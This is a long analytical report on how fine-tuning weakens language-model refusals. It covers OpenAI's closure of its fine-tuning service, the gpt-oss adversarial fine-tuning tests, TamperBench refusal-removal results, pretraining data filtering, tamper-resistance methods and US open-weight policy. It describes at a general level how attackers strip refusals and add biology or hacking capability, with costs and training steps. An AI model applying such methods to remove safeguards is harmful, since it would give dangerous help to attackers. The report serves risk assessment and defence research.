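where θ stands for the original weights, uᵢ for a request, sᵢ for the standing instructions that come with it, and aᵢ for the answer the customer wants. The sum gets smaller as the wanted answers become more probable. Nothing in the formula penalises a change in how the model treats other requests, so if the easiest way to fit the examples is to become more compliant in general, training will tend to do that.

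This could weaken refusals in two ways. The model might stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but no longer refuse the harmful ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested these possibilities on eight open-weight models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fitted a probe to each model, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, producing 138 versions, and applied the original probes to these versions unchanged.

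At the end of the user's request, the probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version. A few tokens later, at the last position before the model starts its answer, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions that had begun to comply more.

One test request was for instructions on robbing a bank. Before fine-tuning, it scored 1.02 at that last position in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. After training on Alpaca, the request scored 0.52 and the model answered it. After training on school mathematics problems, it scored 1.01 and the model refused.

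So the tuned models still encode that a request is harmful, but less of that information reaches the point where they begin to answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless training disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal. The evidence is only correlational, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. Cao and colleagues also studied only open models of at most 32 billion weights, so GPT-4 may have failed in some other way.

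Their results also help show which data are risky. Fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions, nearly all of which had been trained on general instructions or programming requests. Training on mathematics or medical exam questions barely raised compliance, except that mathematics raised it in one model, OLMo 2 13B. Perhaps general instructions teach a model to answer whatever it is asked, while exam questions teach it something narrower.

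That pattern may not be reliable. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after training on the same mathematics problems that left its refusals intact in tests by Cao and colleagues. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also found that changing only the random seed could change compliance by up to 26 points. A developer can't tell from the training data alone whether the model will keep refusing, and has to test the finished model.

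### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI could intervene at several points because training and use both took place on its servers. It screened the examples that customers uploaded, and in 2023 it let them adjust only one training setting, the number of passes over the data. Researchers have shown that such screening does not catch everything.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that OpenAI tests each new model after training in 13 categories, including hate, violence, advice on illegal acts, and instructions for self-harm, each with its own pass mark. If a model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks it from use and tells the customer which category it failed. This check can catch accidental damage, which data screening can't, because the examples contain nothing objectionable. But the categories are broad, and none is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, the abilities that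 most concern governments, though the category for illegal acts presumably covers part of both.

A provider can also add examples of refusals to every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 refusal examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. In both cases, the rate remained well above what it had been before fine-tuning.

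Because OpenAI keeps the tuned weights, it can also monitor, filter or withdraw a tuned model after the customer starts using it.

### The closure and OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026. From that day, organisations that had never used the service could not start using it. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Other customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027.

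Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. This has already happened for many customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Since o4-mini was the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning, that method effectively ended more than two months before the service as a whole.

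OpenAI will shut down the remaining models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains one on the last possible day will be able to use it for eight days. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

In an email to developers explaining the closure, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). OpenAI was therefore seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. The passages Sawers quotes don't mention safety.

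One customer, who posted part of the email in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money. Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) grouped the closure with that of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and said it would make sense if OpenAI was very short of chips. Both explanations are speculation, but they are compatible with the official reason, because a service with falling demand is an obvious one to cut when computing power is scarce.

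The timing also counts against safety as the main motive. OpenAI knew of the 2023 results before they were published, and it spent the next two years adding models and training methods to the service. When it closed the service, it let existing customers keep training models for eight more months. Safety may have influenced the separate decision never to offer GPT-5 for fine-tuning, but OpenAI has not said so.

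### What other providers allow

Anthropic has always been more restrictive than OpenAI. Its customers can fine-tune only the small Claude 3 Haiku, and only through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability in November 2024. Sawers reported that the service was still running in May 2026. By then, according to the software vendor CallSphere, customers still could not fine-tune the larger Sonnet and Opus models, and running a tuned Haiku cost at least $50 an hour, or about $36,000 for a month of continuous use. At that price, the service suits large companies. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* quotes a telecommunications customer that got 73% more positive feedback on its agents' responses.

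Google is the most open of the three, having opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to fine-tuning while OpenAI was winding down its service. That makes it hard to argue that customers no longer want to fine-tune closed models, or that the leading companies have agreed that fine-tuning them is too dangerous. All three still prevent customers from fine-tuning their most capable models.

Customers can also still fine-tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft. Microsoft advertised itself as the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026. New customers had to sign up for those two models by the end of March 2026. Microsoft will run tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI. It also lists GPT-4.1 for fine-tuning.

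### Tinker and the move to open models

Customers who want a newer model than these can fine-tune an open-weight one. Thinking Machines Lab launched its fine-tuning service, Tinker, in October 2025 with 14 models. Its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the company has since added more than 20 models from American developers and Chinese ones such as Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. It added some of these models on the day they were released. Tinker also offers gpt-oss, the open-weight family that OpenAI published in 2025, so customers can still fine-tune an OpenAI model, though not through OpenAI.

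Tinker gives customers more control than OpenAI's service did. With OpenAI's supervised method, customers uploaded a file of examples and OpenAI ran the training. On Tinker, they write the training program themselves and call four functions, which generate text, calculate how the weights should change, apply the change and save the result. Customers can choose the training method and decide what to reward, while Thinking Machines supplies the chips. Google Cloud also sells fine-tuning of open models.

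Fine-tuning can improve a model's abilities as well as change its style. In one example from Thinking Machines, a small Qwen model used software tools correctly 42.9% of the time before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% after a newer method from MIT. The company also says that customers have trained models that beat frontier models at the customers' own tasks, including financial judgement and hardware design. It has an interest in saying so, and these models may be much weaker at other tasks.

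Some software companies have made this kind of training central to their products. Latent Space reported in May 2026 that Cursor and Cognition, which make AI coding tools, had increased their reinforcement training of open models. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, as saying that a few specialised companies train more than ever, while most others now improve the prompts and software around a model instead.

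### Less fine-tuning, or fine-tuning elsewhere?

There seem to be no public figures on what OpenAI's customers did after the closure, but many probably stopped fine-tuning. Someone who only wanted answers in a fixed format can use a newer model with a better prompt, as OpenAI suggests. Stopping has a modest safety benefit, because a model that isn't fine-tuned further keeps the refusals its developer gave it. In tests by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data often weakened refusals, so the closure may improve safety mainly by reducing such accidents.

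Other customers have good reasons to continue fine-tuning. For a company that needs a small, cheap model to handle millions of similar requests, long prompts to a large model may cost too much, and a company that relies on reinforcement training can't replace it with a prompt. If these customers move to open-weight models, the closure doesn't reduce their fine-tuning, which continues without OpenAI's safety tests. They then have to decide whether to test the models themselves, and may not know that even harmless training data can make a model less safe.

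Attackers lost very little from the closure. By April 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. Every model OpenAI offered for fine-tuning was older than GPT-5. An attacker who trains downloaded weights also avoids OpenAI's data screening and the risk of losing an account.

OpenAI's refusal to open GPT-5 to fine-tuning probably made more difference. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight and a half months before Kimi K2.6, an open model that reached its level. The refusal therefore delayed customers' ability to fine-tune a model of that level by at most eight and a half months. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI might not have opened GPT-5 to fine-tuning immediately and another open model may have reached its level before Kimi K2.6.

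## Modifying downloaded models: the gpt-oss tests and attempts at resistance

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which customers could not fine-tune. The same month it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could fine-tune. OpenAI would have no control over these models after release, so its researchers tried to find out beforehand what an attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking.

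### Removing refusals and adding capability

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by stopping it from refusing, which gives the user access to whatever the model already knows, or by adding new knowledge and skills. Removing refusals takes few examples and little money, for both open models and the closed ones that researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service in 2023. Adding capability takes specialised data, people who know how to use it, and usually much more computing power.

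Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured only the removal of refusals. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, searching for the most effective settings each time. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the responses were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five that other researchers had modified to resist tampering. Size gave no protection in a smaller trial, where Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples and the 8B version scored 0.83.

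An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but could answer few questions correctly. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the exam. An attacker would gain little from such a model, even if its harm score was high.

Fine-tuning has become cheaper partly because of a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large square grids. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a grid *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin grids, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *d* columns, so that the layer uses

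W + BA.

The number of trainable parameters falls from d² to 2dr. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, 16.8 million parameters become 131,000, less than 1% of the original number. Training then needs less memory and fewer chips.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that even an attack of several thousand training steps (each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples) may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many people who want a model without refusals needn't train one, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

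### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers used OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

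The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. They then tried to make the model more capable. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

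Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with it. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

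METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to the High level, but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### Results in biology and hacking

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
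| Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological risks | Lower | About level with all three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside biology tests | About level on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

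Fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores substantially. On the long-answer questions, the released model scored 0 because it refused every one, while the tuned model scored above the expert baseline. The tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that weakness. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from access to a browser. The specialist training seems to have contributed less.

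The hacking results fit this. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped, and training on the challenges raised the professional-level score by less than the margin of error. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or dropped a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and more practice at hacking didn't fix these problems.

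Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why the company released the models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available, so its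 marginal risk was small.

The case for "below High" is fairly strong, since the simulated attacker was better equipped than nearly any real one. The comparison with other open models is weaker. The finding that a rival already scored at or near gpt-oss applies to the released version without browsing. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the rivals, so this comparison exaggerates its lead. Measuring how much worse gpt-oss made the worst case would require fine-tuning all four models in the same way, which OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do.

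The tests may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple software around the model, and did not try resuming pre-training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A patient attacker could try to improve on all three. The researchers also warned against looking only at the risk that each release adds, because a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach the High level.

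### What has changed since the tests

Nothing published since contradicts the findings about gpt-oss, but they are of little use for judging the open models of 2026. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well below the High level in hacking, but a year later the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build exploits without help.

An attacker in late 2026 therefore has little reason to spend a million dollars teaching gpt-oss to hack, because downloading a newer model and removing any refusals would be cheaper and more effective. As open models improve, expensive fine-tuning to teach dangerous abilities matters less, because the downloaded models already have more of those abilities. gpt-oss also adds less risk than it did when it was new, though people were still downloading the larger model more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

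Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues call such tests a necessary step in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, co-wrote the framework, which gives it some authority. According to the framework, Zhipu first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. This account of the release does not mention a hostile fine-tuning test.

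Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which also explains how the company assessed Inkling, recommends a similar sequence. The developer offers monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning before releasing the weights, and opens each stage only when the evidence supports it. The company argues that waiting can make a release safer because defenders may catch up in the meantime. But the delay lasts only as long as the developer chooses, and the stages end once it releases the weights.

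### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

Removing refusals would matter less if the model had no dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

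The filter flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list of technical terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strict version removed every flagged document. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in a shorter final phase it used a small language model to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The check used less than 1% of the computing used for the model being trained.

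O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

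O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that had been removed from their training data, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They had never taught these models to refuse, so the attack measured only added knowledge. The models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a rival defence.

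The resistance looks less impressive when measured in dollars. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost about $170 at $5 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Hugging Face's price for hosting Inkling. At Tinker's prices, training on 305 million tokens would cost about $120 for a small model and $9,800 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. Nobody knows whether a model that large would need more or less text to recover what a filter had removed.

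The data would probably cost more than the computing. The attack used 24,453 specialist documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests together cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this research substitute. So filtering might stop an amateur with a rented chip, but it would do less against a state laboratory, which may already have the documents and experts.

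An attacker can also skip the training and give the model the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such documents itself. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search without a model, which limits the harm. But a novice may not know what to look for or how to read it. Casper and colleagues say nobody has directly tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at searching for information about it than a model that has that knowledge.

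### Other filtering experiments

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It applied the filters it had built for GPT-4o to gpt-oss's training data and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After refusals were removed from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

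The most likely explanation is that a model can learn most of what a dataset contains from half of it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly everything their filter could find and accepted the loss of many harmless documents. The comparison with o4-mini also provides little evidence about OpenAI's older filters, because it was designed around the halved datasets. Wallace and colleagues found the result reassuring in one respect, because if halving the data made so little difference to gpt-oss, an attacker might not gain much by putting the rest back.

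In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data before training. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing. The model kept its useful abilities, but it also retained much of the harmful knowledge.

Filtering individual tokens out of the training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford test this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which lets a useful paper stay in the data without its worst passages. Their filtered models were ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than models treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Filtering also suppressed the unwanted subject more in larger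 models. This is encouraging, although their largest model had 1.8 billion weights and frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

Models trained on biological sequences raise the same problem. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, which have both harmless and harmful applications. Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much protection the filter had given. The 2026 paper trains protein models of several sizes with different levels of filtering to measure how much computing an attacker needs to recover the abilities that filtering removed.

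Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It works on factual knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as laboratory virology. It does not reliably prevent toxic language or willingness to help with crimes, and models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to behave badly in these ways, and may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list filtering for hacking as an open question, and hacking is the field in which open models have recently become most dangerous.

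### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also start from a finished model and train it so that later fine-tuning fails. One family of methods simulates attacks during training. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

U(θ) + λ × average of H(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a.

Here a(θ) stands for the weights after attack a. U is large when the original model does ordinary work badly, and H is large when the attacked model gives harmful help. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. If training succeeds, an attacker who starts from θ makes little progress.

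The formula covers only the simulated attacks. Real attackers can train for longer, use different data or change the model in some other way. Simulating attacks also takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to run many of them during training, so the developer has reason to keep each one short.

Hossain and colleagues found that such defences gave weak protection and made models much less capable. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst harm score of Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's score on a general exam from about 45% to 18%. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

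Two of these defences did better against a weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers adjusted a defence called Booster to this attack, it cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A full-strength attack still pushed the score above 0.8. Booster might therefore protect a company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but a determined attacker would get past it.

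Unlearning has a similar record. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods, suggesting that these methods hide knowledge rather than remove it. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but Casper and colleagues find that the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence. The developers may have tried too few attacks.

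Circuit breaking, a defence of this type, can still fill a gap that filtering leaves. It trains a model to scramble its own internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models with circuit breaking struggled to use dangerous information even from documents they were given, which filtering alone could not achieve. Combining the two gave the broadest protection, but every defence, including the combination, failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the documents.

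The researchers also trained the models on fake documents containing false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This often raised the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology, perhaps because the documents taught them enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

### Unsolved problems in 2026

Several of the 16 open technical problems that Casper and colleagues set out concern whether any of these defences could matter in practice. Researchers measure resistance in training steps, tokens, computing or effort, and have no agreed way to compare these measures. They have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning, although merging two models or compressing one can also weaken safeguards. It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering because they learn more from each document, and whether a model can piece together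 dangerous knowledge from harmless text that passes the filter.

Some researchers are looking for ways to release only part of a model. For example, a developer could keep some layers on its own servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the missing portion grows. Encryption can let a model run without revealing its weights, but it works only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times more.

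*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering dangerous knowledge into separate modules during pre-training. A developer could then publish the model without its virology module, for example, and offer the complete version to approved biologists through an API. In experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, one modular model nearly matched several separately filtered models. But Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says the tests measured only how well the models predict text, not how they perform on real tasks. It has not used the method in any Claude model, and it warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

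No one has yet worked out how long these defences would delay an attacker. The 10,000 steps in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment took less than a day, so any longer delay would have to come from collecting the data. O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort of building such a dataset and the harm it enables is poorly understood. For a model without filtering, the delay is close to zero, because the attacker only needs to remove its refusals.

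## The United States' choice to leave open weights unrestricted

Anyone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can remove its refusals within minutes, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading has to act before the developer publishes the weights. The United States considered restricting open weights in 2024, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify it and advised the government to monitor the risks instead. By late 2026 open models had become far more capable, but the government still placed no general limit on publishing weights.

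### What NTIA weighed

President Biden had asked for the advice in an October 2023 executive order. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. NTIA received 332 public comments and considered three policies.

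Under the first option, the government would restrict publication, either by banning it for some models or by making developers widen access in stages. NTIA expected this to hinder research and perhaps drive talent and investment abroad. If the restriction covered only large models, it also wouldn't apply to image generators with well under ten billion weights, which people use to make sexual images of children.

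The opposite policy was to leave developers alone, or to promote open models through subsidies and government purchasing. NTIA thought this would leave the government less able to understand or respond to new risks. The remaining option was to monitor the models and prepare to intervene, which would cost public money and might burden small companies with disclosure rules.

NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence of harm was limited. It wrote that, as of mid-2024, no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Future models might, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA found the added risk of hacking unclear, since criminals already had free tools and might not change their methods. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they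 never would be.

Part of the problem was a lack of research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had tested models deliberately trained on material such as virology papers. The finding of "no uplift" therefore applied only to the models tested.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence through research and audits, including compulsory audits if appropriate, and define warning signs and thresholds. It also recommended that the government measure how long open models take to match closed ones and keep enough experts on staff to interpret the results. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures.

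NTIA acknowledged that under this plan, proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its weights are released, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA partly addressed this by treating the leading closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years. In 2026 that warning came with Mythos Preview, which could build exploits unaided. GLM-5.3 matched that ability within five months. That is little time to pass a law, and an American law would not have bound GLM-5.3's Chinese developer, Zhipu.

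### Federal policy since the report

The government has done some of the monitoring through CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models, but there seems to be no published threshold at which it would restrict a release.

Biden's last rule on AI exports, in January 2025, covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that month and withdrew the export rule in May. His AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called on the government to encourage open-weight models.

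Trump signed a further order on 2 June 2026, which led to a voluntary scheme for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported from three anonymous sources that the scheme would exempt open-weight models. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described a narrower exemption for American open-weight models in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), and said exempt models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The White House did not publish the scheme, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models it covered as unresolved.

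If these accounts are right, the government asks to test models that their providers could still withdraw but exempts open models, which nobody can recall after release. The exemption made more sense while open models were much weaker. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but rejects the exemption, arguing that developers of open models should also have to reduce foreseeable risks. The government could require this without forbidding publication. For example, it could make developers test their models after hostile fine-tuning, a test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

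Restrictions remain under discussion. Some officials suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the industry campaigned against them. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

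### The marginal-risk test

NTIA did not ask whether an open model could do harm. It asked about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could do already, and counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater with published weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

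The result depends heavily on the baseline. To use invented numbers, a developer might want to publish a model that an amateur could use to complete 48 of 100 hacking tasks.

| Baseline | Tasks the amateur can complete | Tasks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine and free hacking tools | 10 | 38 |
| Closed model with safeguards | 30 | 18 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 40 | 8 |
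| Closed model without safeguards, for approved users only | 70 | −22 |

Under NTIA's conditions, the release adds eight tasks, not the 38 that a critic could cite. Eight is the smallest of the three figures that remain after excluding the developer's comparison with a much better existing model. That comparison is misleading because the amateur can't use that model.

GLM-5.3 raises the same issue. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, compares the model's ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public. GLM-5.3 added little compared with all existing models but a good deal compared with those anyone could download, since government testers had identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

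Many small increases can also add up to a large one. If five developers, one after another, each publish a model that adds eight tasks, the amateur's total rises from 40 to 80 tasks, yet every release stays under a limit of ten added tasks. Wallace and colleagues raised this objection when they tested gpt-oss.

A defender of the test can answer that withholding a model prevents only the harm that the model would add. Earlier models stay public whatever the developer does. NTIA also wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

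That answer works for a single developer deciding about a single model, but less well for a government, whose rule would apply to the whole series. The government could fix the baseline at 40 and keep the limit at ten, so that the first model (48) would pass and the second (56) would not. But this helps only if the rule reaches every relevant developer. If foreign developers publish the same five models, the total still reaches 80.

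### Reasons to restrict weights

Supporters of restriction point out that nobody can recall published weights. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a system that passes files directly between users and has no central copy to delete.

The weights of a very large model are still hard to use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most people will run it in a commercial data centre. NTIA noted that takedown requests may work better in data centres. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Pressure on data centres would probably inconvenience ordinary customers more than a criminal who rents chips under a false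 name. It would also have little effect once a smaller model had the same abilities.

Another reason is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The House chairs estimate that removing them from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that customers can also remove a closed model's refusals through the provider's fine-tuning service. This objection has weakened since OpenAI began closing its service, and it doesn't apply to the leading companies' best models, which customers can't fine-tune.

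Finally, a developer can't see what people do with weights on their own machines. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, replies that restrictions would push users towards channels with even less oversight. In a survey that Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. But employees can break such a rule only because the tools are available, and nobody can download weights that haven't been published.

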